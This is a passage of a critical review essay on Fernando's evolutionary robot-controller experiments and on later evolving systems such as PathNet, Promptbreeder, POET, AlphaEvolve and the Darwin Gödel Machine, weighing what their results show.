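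The last row of the table concerns feedback. When Churchill and colleagues replaced the vertical accelerometer, which both A and B read, with one for a different axis, the torso swung from side to side and the score fell from 807 to 467. They called the evolved behaviour "a true closed-loop solution", meaning that the robot adjusts its movements to what it senses. The swap shows that the networks use the signal and don't just play back a fixed movement. However, a misleading signal could also disrupt a controller that needs suitable input values but doesn't use them to correct its movements. Replaying the accelerometer readings from an earlier successful trial would distinguish the two cases, because a robot that corrects itself should do worse with a recording than with live readings.

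Starting the robot face down also made evolution much faster, and it led to a simple solution that exploited that position. Churchill and colleagues show the best behaviour after 1,400 evaluations. The difficulty of a game thus depends on the starting position, which the experimenters chose.

### Bouncing in a baby harness

The last task put the physical Nao in a Jolly Jumper, a harness that hangs from a spring and lets a baby bounce. The idea came from the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen, who described how infants in such a bouncer find movements that work and then tune them. Fitness was the total change in the vertical accelerometer reading z over a trial:

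f = Σ |z(t+1) − z(t)|, summed over t = 1 to 100

Each time step lasted a tenth of a second. Readings of 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 give a score of 8, and a steady reading of 4 scores nothing. But readings of 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 also score 8, so a quick shake scores as much as a slower bounce with twice the range. The formula rewards jerky movement in general, including bouncing.

Churchill and colleagues first kept the network's structure fixed and evolved only its settings. Four atoms generated rhythmic movements of the knees and ankles. Two reflexes could take over when the force sensors in the feet gave a strong enough reading. A population of ten went through 800 evaluations. The robot soon learned to kick. After 120 evaluations its feet got stuck on the cushion beneath it, and it began drawing the knee far back before kicking. Once the feet came free, it settled on a fast kick with the right leg.

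After 350 evaluations the researchers removed the cushion and left the robot hanging above the ground. Scores fell sharply because the old strategies had depended on contact. The population adapted, and scores returned to their earlier level by about evaluation 500. The best score later exceeded 9.

Accumulation of adaptation requires keeping the old skill as well as recovering in this way. Fernando's July 2013 notes, which include *Darwinian Neurodynamics (3)*, describe what appears to be the same run. He writes that the group did not put the cushion back to see whether the robot still remembered the first solution, because he was sure it had forgotten. The design included an archive for storing earlier solutions, but this run did not use it.

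The July notes also record two bouncing runs that do not appear in the 2014 paper. In one of them, on 10 July, Fernando let the controller read the accelerometer during the trial, which until then only the game had done. He watched the robot and wrote down what it did:

- At 40 evaluations, some controllers bent the legs and swung passively, while others pushed rhythmically with the right knee.
- At 100, he thought the two legs were beginning to work together.
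- At 230, a controller appeared that hopped on the left leg and kept the right one bent out of the way.
- By 260, hopping had spread through the population, and fitness had risen from under 8 to about 10.
- At 380, fitness was still about 10, and only small details were changing.

Fernando suspected that the population was stuck at a local optimum that "a behavioural insight would be required to break out of". Two-legged bouncing might have worked better, but switching to it from one-legged hopping would require several coordinated changes, which were unlikely to arise in a population of near-identical hoppers. He suggested bringing in stored material or changing the network's structure, perhaps only when progress had stopped. In the other run, he rewarded efficient movement by dividing the bounce score by the electric current that the knees and ankles used. One-legged hopping evolved again,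 and he wrote that he was bored of it.

He also noticed that the heavily used left ankle seemed to be weakening, and he supposed that the robot was reducing the joint's stiffness. This could favour controllers that used other joints, even without a penalty for effort. But it also meant the same controller might score differently early and late in a run.

In one run in the 2014 paper, the structure could change. The population started as 20 copies of a small network that moved the left knee back and forth. To protect new structures, Churchill and colleagues borrowed the idea of species from NEAT, the method Fernando had studied in July, and divided each compartment's score by the size of its species. A compartment scoring 8 in a species of four would count as 2, so a newcomer scoring 3 in a species of its own could beat it. They also blocked structural mutations until a compartment had gone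 through more than three mutations, which gave it time to tune its settings. As printed, the rule for assigning species puts two compartments together when their similarity falls below a threshold. That would group unlike networks, so the rule probably contains a mistake.

This run lasted 11 hours on the real robot. The starting network scored between 3 and 5. The best scores rose from 5 to 6.5 between evaluations 500 and 1,000, and to about 8.5 by evaluation 1,500. In the best final compartment, one rhythm-generating atom drove both hips, the left shoulder and the right knee. Another network acted on the same knee and could interrupt the rhythm, adding further oscillations. The robot kicked rapidly, as one might expect from the scoring formula.

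Evolution had extended a controller for one knee into one for several limbs. Yet the final score was no higher than those of the fixed structure, which had scored above 9 in 800 evaluations. The robot's feet touched the floor in one case, while in the other they touched a cushion at first and then nothing. A fair comparison would need the same set-up and starting movement for both.

### What the runs can support

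The improvements in the graphs are large enough to show that the algorithm can find better controllers, and the long run on a physical robot shows that it can do so outside simulation. Churchill and colleagues describe only one run for each setting and give no averages over repeated runs, so it is unknown how reliably the algorithm finds better controllers.

Scores from the bouncer were also noisy. The robot rested for only three seconds between trials, so the spring could still be moving and the starting position could vary. Picking out the best of these noisy scores exaggerates progress. If ten equally good controllers had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would average about 1.5 above their true level. Retesting the best controllers from the beginning and end of a run would have removed this bias.

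The more serious gap is that nobody ran random search, a hill-climber or ordinary NEAT on the same tasks for the same number of evaluations. Fernando's 2012 paper had compared methods in simulation, but the robot experiments always used copying, so they cannot show whether copying helped. People had also written every fitness function and designed several of the starting networks.

The authors wrote that they had "not yet achieved the accumulation of adaptation", which was their main aim. They claimed only that separate networks suitable for recombination could evolve for different tasks. The 2014 experiments did not test whether recombining these networks would help.

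Fernando had planned such tests in *Darwinian Neurodynamics (3)*, hoping to have results for the conference exhibit that summer. The robot would first learn to bounce, swing and rotate in the harness using its knees and ankles. It would then face six tasks that joined two of these movements in sequence, such as five seconds of bouncing followed by five of swinging, and three tasks that required two movements at once. The group's software, the Evolutionary Robot Operating System (EROS), could not yet run one stored compartment after another, which Fernando called "a failing of the current EROS algorithm". For simultaneous movements, he proposed averaging the commands that two compartments sent to the same motor. This could easily fail, because if bouncing requires a knee angle of 20 degrees when swinging requires 60, an angle of 40 may suit neither.

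The 2014 paper contains no results from these tests. It attributes the difficulty to the richness of the architecture, which allows so many kinds of atoms and connections that only a tiny fraction of the possible networks are useful. Churchill and colleagues called the design "too rich", though they also saw this richness as a strength. They called for ways to control the flow of signals between atoms, but recognised that this would make the search even harder. They also suggested starting with existing modular controllers and mutating them. One of their two examples was Tani and Nolfi's network, which Part 1 had criticised.

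### Whether games evolved

The robot's games do not appear to have evolved in any of this work. In February 2013, *Action Molecule for Visual Reaching* described the fitness of games as undefined for the time being, because Fernando had only one molecule and one game. In April, in *Game Evolution*, he tested separate groups of actors on two opposite games and found that the interference stopped, but he had written both games himself.

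In the same note, Fernando planned a way to change the games. He would take two of them, evolve actors on each for 100 generations, mutate the better game, and keep the mutant only if it was an improvement. A mutation would choose a new pair of sensor readings and a new way to combine them, such as a sum or a difference. He had not decided how to judge the games, but considered the mean score, the variance or a weighted mixture of both.

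The plan would have taken a lot of robot time. Testing each game once would have taken four hours, assuming 100 generations, the 20 evaluations per generation used in the later distance task, and the April rate of 1,000 evaluations in two hours. The notes include no results for the plan, and the scoring rule stayed fixed in every experiment in the 2014 paper.

While writing the April plan, Fernando had already found a deeper problem than robot time. Nearly all games that only combine sensor readings are trivial. A hundred sensors give 4,950 pairs, and four ways of combining each pair make 19,800 games. In most of them the robot only has to push some reading up or down. He thought selecting for variance would not be enough to escape the trivial ones. Games could be richer if they scored what happens inside the actors, such as how surprising the latest readings are according to a classifier,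 but then someone has to decide that surprise is worth pursuing. Fernando wrote that he was "back to square 1 with the reward function", and concluded that a curious robot needs some fairly high-level values built in from the start.

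## Later work on evolving networks, prompts and agents

Fernando returned to the accumulation of skills in 2017, now at Google DeepMind and using neural networks instead of a robot. His method predated the Darwinian brain papers and dated from *Evolvable neuronal paths*, which he published with Vasas, Szathmáry and Husbands in 2011. *Evolvable neuronal paths* proposed that a brain might copy and select paths of activity through a network. Overlapping paths share credit for success, as the robot's chains of actions later did.

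In *Action grammar*, Fernando wrote that his chains of actions link "very nicely with the path evolution algorithm", and he called the 2011 article "my completely unread paper". The robot architecture and his 2017 system therefore both derive from the 2011 work.

The papers on Fernando's two best-known later systems of this kind cite neither part of "Design for a Darwinian Brain", though the 2013 pair may still have shaped his thinking. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) write in *PathNet* that they first conceived the system within Darwinian neurodynamics, and they cite the 2011 article and the 2012 critique of neural Darwinism. Fernando's 2023 paper on evolving prompts cites none of his papers on the brain.

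### Paths through a shared network

The 2011 algorithm evolved both the path and the strengths of its connections, and it did about as well as a standard genetic algorithm on combinatorial problems. PathNet evolves only the path and leaves the connection weights to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. In the simplest experiment, the network had three layers of ten small modules, and a path could use up to three modules per layer. The first task was to tell two handwritten digits apart under heavy noise:

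1. The program creates 64 random paths.
2. It picks two, trains each on 50 batches of 16 images, and scores each by the share of images it classifies correctly.
3. A copy of the winner overwrites the loser. Each entry in the copy has a one-in-nine chance of mutating, which can swap a module for one up to two places away.
4. Once the network has mastered the task, the program freezes the best path, resets all other modules to random values, and starts a new population on a second pair of digits.

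Later learning cannot damage a frozen path, and new paths can still run through it. PathNet thus has a way to keep and reuse skills, which the Nao experiments lacked. PathNet took an average of 167 generations to learn both digit tasks, compared with 195 when each task had its own network and 229 when one network learned the first task and then retrained on the second.

When PathNet learned one Atari game and then a second, its scores over the course of training on the second averaged 1.33 times those of a network that learned that game from scratch. Ordinary retraining averaged 1.16 times. The comparison favours PathNet, because the researchers reported the best of 243 settings for it and, in at least some of the comparisons, the best of 45 for the controls. One pair of games also raises the averages considerably, as PathNet scored 6.86 times the control on Robotank after learning River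 Raid. Without that pair, the averages fall to about 1.17 for PathNet and 1.05 for retraining, so PathNet's advantage remains but is modest.

People chose the tasks and decided when to switch. The experiments used only two tasks in sequence, and each frozen path leaves fewer free modules for the next task. In some maze games, Fernando and colleagues let successful modules copy their weights into other modules. This resembles the duplicating and diverging modules that he had described to a reviewer as the new idea in Part 1. The copying helped on some games, and they were still investigating its benefits.

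### Prompts that rewrite prompts

By 2023 large language models offered another material to evolve. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved the instructions that people put in front of a question to get a better answer. Each unit of evolution usually contains two such task-prompts and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for changing them. If P is a task-prompt, M a mutation-prompt and H a fixed instruction for improving mutation-prompts, the language model produces the variants:

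P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The plus sign joins two pieces of text. For example, M might be "Make a variant of the prompt" and P an instruction to solve a word problem. Selection uses the same kind of tournament as on the Nao, and each unit is tested on 100 random training questions. A population of 50 units typically evolved for 20 to 30 generations.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder scored 83.9%. A rival method that used a single fixed mutation-prompt scored 80.2%, and the hand-designed Plan-and-Solve+ prompt scored 60.5% with the same language model. These scores are now only of historical interest. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which suggests that evolution had found a quirk of the model rather than a strategy for reasoning. Promptbreeder produced longer instructions for other tasks, including two prompts for detecting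 hate speech that scored 89%, against 80% for a simple hand-written one.

Promptbreeder improves its own means of variation, which the robot could not do. But selection acts on mutation-prompts only indirectly, because a mutation-prompt survives when the task-prompts in its unit score well, even if it has just made them worse. When the researchers removed the self-referential operators one at a time, performance fell in nearly all cases. The largest benefit came from rewriting the problem description at the start, before any selection.

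Fernando and colleagues also acknowledged that the order in which prompts run stays fixed. They suggested that thought might be a "reconfigurable open-ended self-prompting process". This resembles the idea in Part 1, but with sentences instead of spike trains.

### Inventing the problems

Neither system invents its own tasks. In the best-known early attempt to do so, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a different group (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses together with neural networks that steer a simulated two-legged walker. They credit earlier work on co-evolving mazes and maze-solvers, among other methods, and cite PowerPlay as another approach, so although POET resembles Fernando's games, there is no documented evidence that it derives from them.

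POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. When a walker does well enough on its course, POET mutates the course, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump. POET then tests the walker on the new course and keeps the course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300, favoring courses unlike the existing ones. Each walker keeps training on its own course, and POET regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better there.

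POET's score limits distinguish courses that are too hard from courses that are too easy, whereas Fernando's variance measure can be zero for both.

Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses that POET had solved. In the three single-obstacle examples, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while success required 230. Many of these walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling. Choosing courses that POET had already solved favours POET, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation, so training on intermediate problems clearly helped.

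However, POET invents only the obstacles. People define the reward, which is the same for every course and is mostly for moving forward. POET also drops its oldest courses when the population is full, and walkers may lose the skills they used on them. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET*, attributes the original's shortfall partly to its limited space of problems.

In 2024, OMNI-EPIC removed part of this limit by having a language model write both the environment and the reward as code. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the system then keeps tasks that are both learnable and interesting. Fernando had concluded in 2013 that a robot would need high-level values to escape trivial games. A language model can supply a rough version of these values because it has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

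### Programs that rewrite programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs by selection, using language models to propose the changes. It stores scored programs in a database, prompts a model with some of them to get an edit, and runs the result. It can also evolve the instructions it gives the model, as Promptbreeder does. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case on Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49.

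The user writes the function that scores the programs. *AlphaEvolve* describes the human as defining "What?" and the system as working out "How?". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers the system's later use in mathematics, also says that the user typically provides the evaluator. Precise scoring helps explain why the method works so well on problems with checkable answers, but a scoring function written by the user leaves out the part of Fernando's design in which the robot sets its own games.

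The Darwin Gödel Machine takes self-modification further. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They list POET and Fernando's later Promptbreeder among their inspirations.

The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. An agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system chooses future parents from the whole archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the software benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. Versions of the system without the archive, or with a fixed agent making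 the changes, did worse.

The archive is also relevant to Fernando's problem with the bouncing robot, where the population got stuck on one-legged hopping. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Tournament selection in a small population would probably have eliminated them.

A high score does not guarantee good offspring, as the variance of games had already shown. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, tries to select directly for evolvability by scoring an agent on its whole line of descent. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks but its descendants solve only 10 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants 28 of 40. A's line, counting A itself, has a success rate of 32% and B's has 64%, so the search is more likely to breed from B.

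Agents in the original Darwin Gödel Machine followed a hand-written procedure for looking for improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. When their system predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper, its median accuracy across five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the right format, so the rise exaggerates the gain. A version of the older system that people had customised for the task reached 0.59, which was not a statistically significant difference from 0.71.

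Their transfer test is more informative. The original improvement procedure produced no gain in median score when it had 50 attempts to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics, but a procedure that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards produced a substantial gain. The system had therefore learned something general about making improvements. Zhang and colleagues note that their tasks and scoring stayed fixed and that they had not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

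### Scoring rules under selection

The closest match to Fernando's evolving games is *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026), which evolves agents together with the evaluators that score them. The search runs in stages. Throughout a stage, the same evaluator scores all the agents, while the program separately tests other evaluators against known answers or human judgments. At the end of the stage, the program replaces the current evaluator only if another did better on that test. When it makes a replacement, it deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

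On the software benchmark DeepSWE, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of unseen tasks solved to 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with fixed evaluation. Evolving evaluators also raised the acceptance rate of research papers written by agents from 21.8% to 40.5%. AI reviewers decided which papers to accept, so this result is weaker evidence than software that passes its tests.

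Fernando would have judged a game by how much its players' scores varied, which can reward noise. Iacob and colleagues instead judge an evaluator by whether it agrees with an outside standard. This makes evolving evaluators workable, but it means that people decide what counts as good and the system only finds better ways to measure it.

Other work from 2026 loosens different constraints. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas and Hazra (2026) have language models write both environments and the policies that act in them. The agent uses a weighted mixture of policies, chosen to perform robustly across all the environments so far, to prevent forgetting. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents revise their own code using records of earlier attempts. No score guides the search, though people still set two broad directions for it. The most open-ended prompt in *RSI-Env* (2026) tells an agent to choose its own direction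 of improvement without getting worse at what it can already do. This comes close to the aims of the 2013 papers, but it relies on a capable model following the instruction, with no mechanism to enforce it.

| System | Source of goals | Old skills | Can it improve its means of variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathNet | People | Frozen inside the network | No |
| Promptbreeder | People | No guarantee | Yes, by evolving mutation-prompts |
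| POET | Invented courses, fixed reward | No guarantee | No |
| AlphaEvolve | People | Old programs stay in a database | Partly, by evolving its instructions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People | Old agents stay in an archive | Partly, by editing its own code |
| Hyperagents | People | Old agents stay in an archive | Yes, including the improvement procedure |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Evolving evaluators tied to human standards | Old agents stay in an archive | Yes, including the improvement procedure |

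An archive keeps earlier agents, but the newest agent may have lost skills that its ancestors had. PathNet and COvolve protect skills within the system that is in use.

### Copying in the brain

Computers copy files perfectly, so the success of these programs is no evidence that neurons can copy patterns. Research on that question has continued mainly through simulation. In *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (2016), Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, including Harold de Vladar and Szathmáry, built a model from attractor networks, which settle into a stored pattern when they receive a similar one. The networks recall candidate solutions, and other networks learn the better ones. Errors in recall and transmission create variation. The model copies patterns of activity, so it avoids the difficulty of reproducing a circuit connection by connection.

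In *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, Dániel Czégel, Szathmáry and colleagues had better-performing recurrent networks train others to reproduce their output. The population of networks could keep improving on difficult combinatorial problems. Above a certain level of noise, however, it could no longer keep its gains, a limit that Fernando, following Eigen, had expected in Part 1.

The link to experimental data is indirect. In *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem*, Fedor, Zachar and colleagues (2017) tested an attractor model on a puzzle that asks for four trees at equal distances from one another. The solution is to plant one on a hill. Suitable training and hints helped the model, as they had helped people in an earlier experiment, but they would also help many other kinds of search. Recordings that showed one group of neurons acquiring a pattern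 from another, and the brain then selecting among the variants, would be stronger evidence, but none of these studies provides them.

### Whether thought needs explicit symbols

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) more directly challenged Part 1's other premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks without symbols don't explain why thought is systematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they trained a standard network on a long series of small artificial languages, each with different word meanings. The network learned to combine new words about as well as people did. But it failed completely on tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentences than it had seen, so it had gained a good deal of systematicity but not full productivity.

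Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks could handle new combinations of familiar parts if the models and training data were large enough and the training examples covered the possible tasks well. When a network succeeded, a linear readout could recover the parts of the task from its internal activity. This partly supports Fernando's view, since the network had developed separable parts. But it does not show explicit rules acting on tokens, which his definition of a physical symbol system requires, and nobody had built such rules into the networks.

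A defender of Part 1 can reply that language and code supply the symbols. Promptbreeder evolves sentences and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves Python, and both English and Python are productive, systematic and compositional. Comparing POET with OMNI-EPIC offers some support for this reply. POET's courses were short lists of numbers with maximum values, and its space of problems proved too limited. OMNI-EPIC used code instead, which opened a much larger space.

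The reply shows that symbol structures are a good thing to evolve, which is only part of what Fernando claimed. In these systems, a neural network trained on examples reads the symbols and writes the new variants. An open-ended system may therefore need symbols to work on, but not the dedicated machinery for rewriting them that Fernando tried to build from spikes in Part 1.
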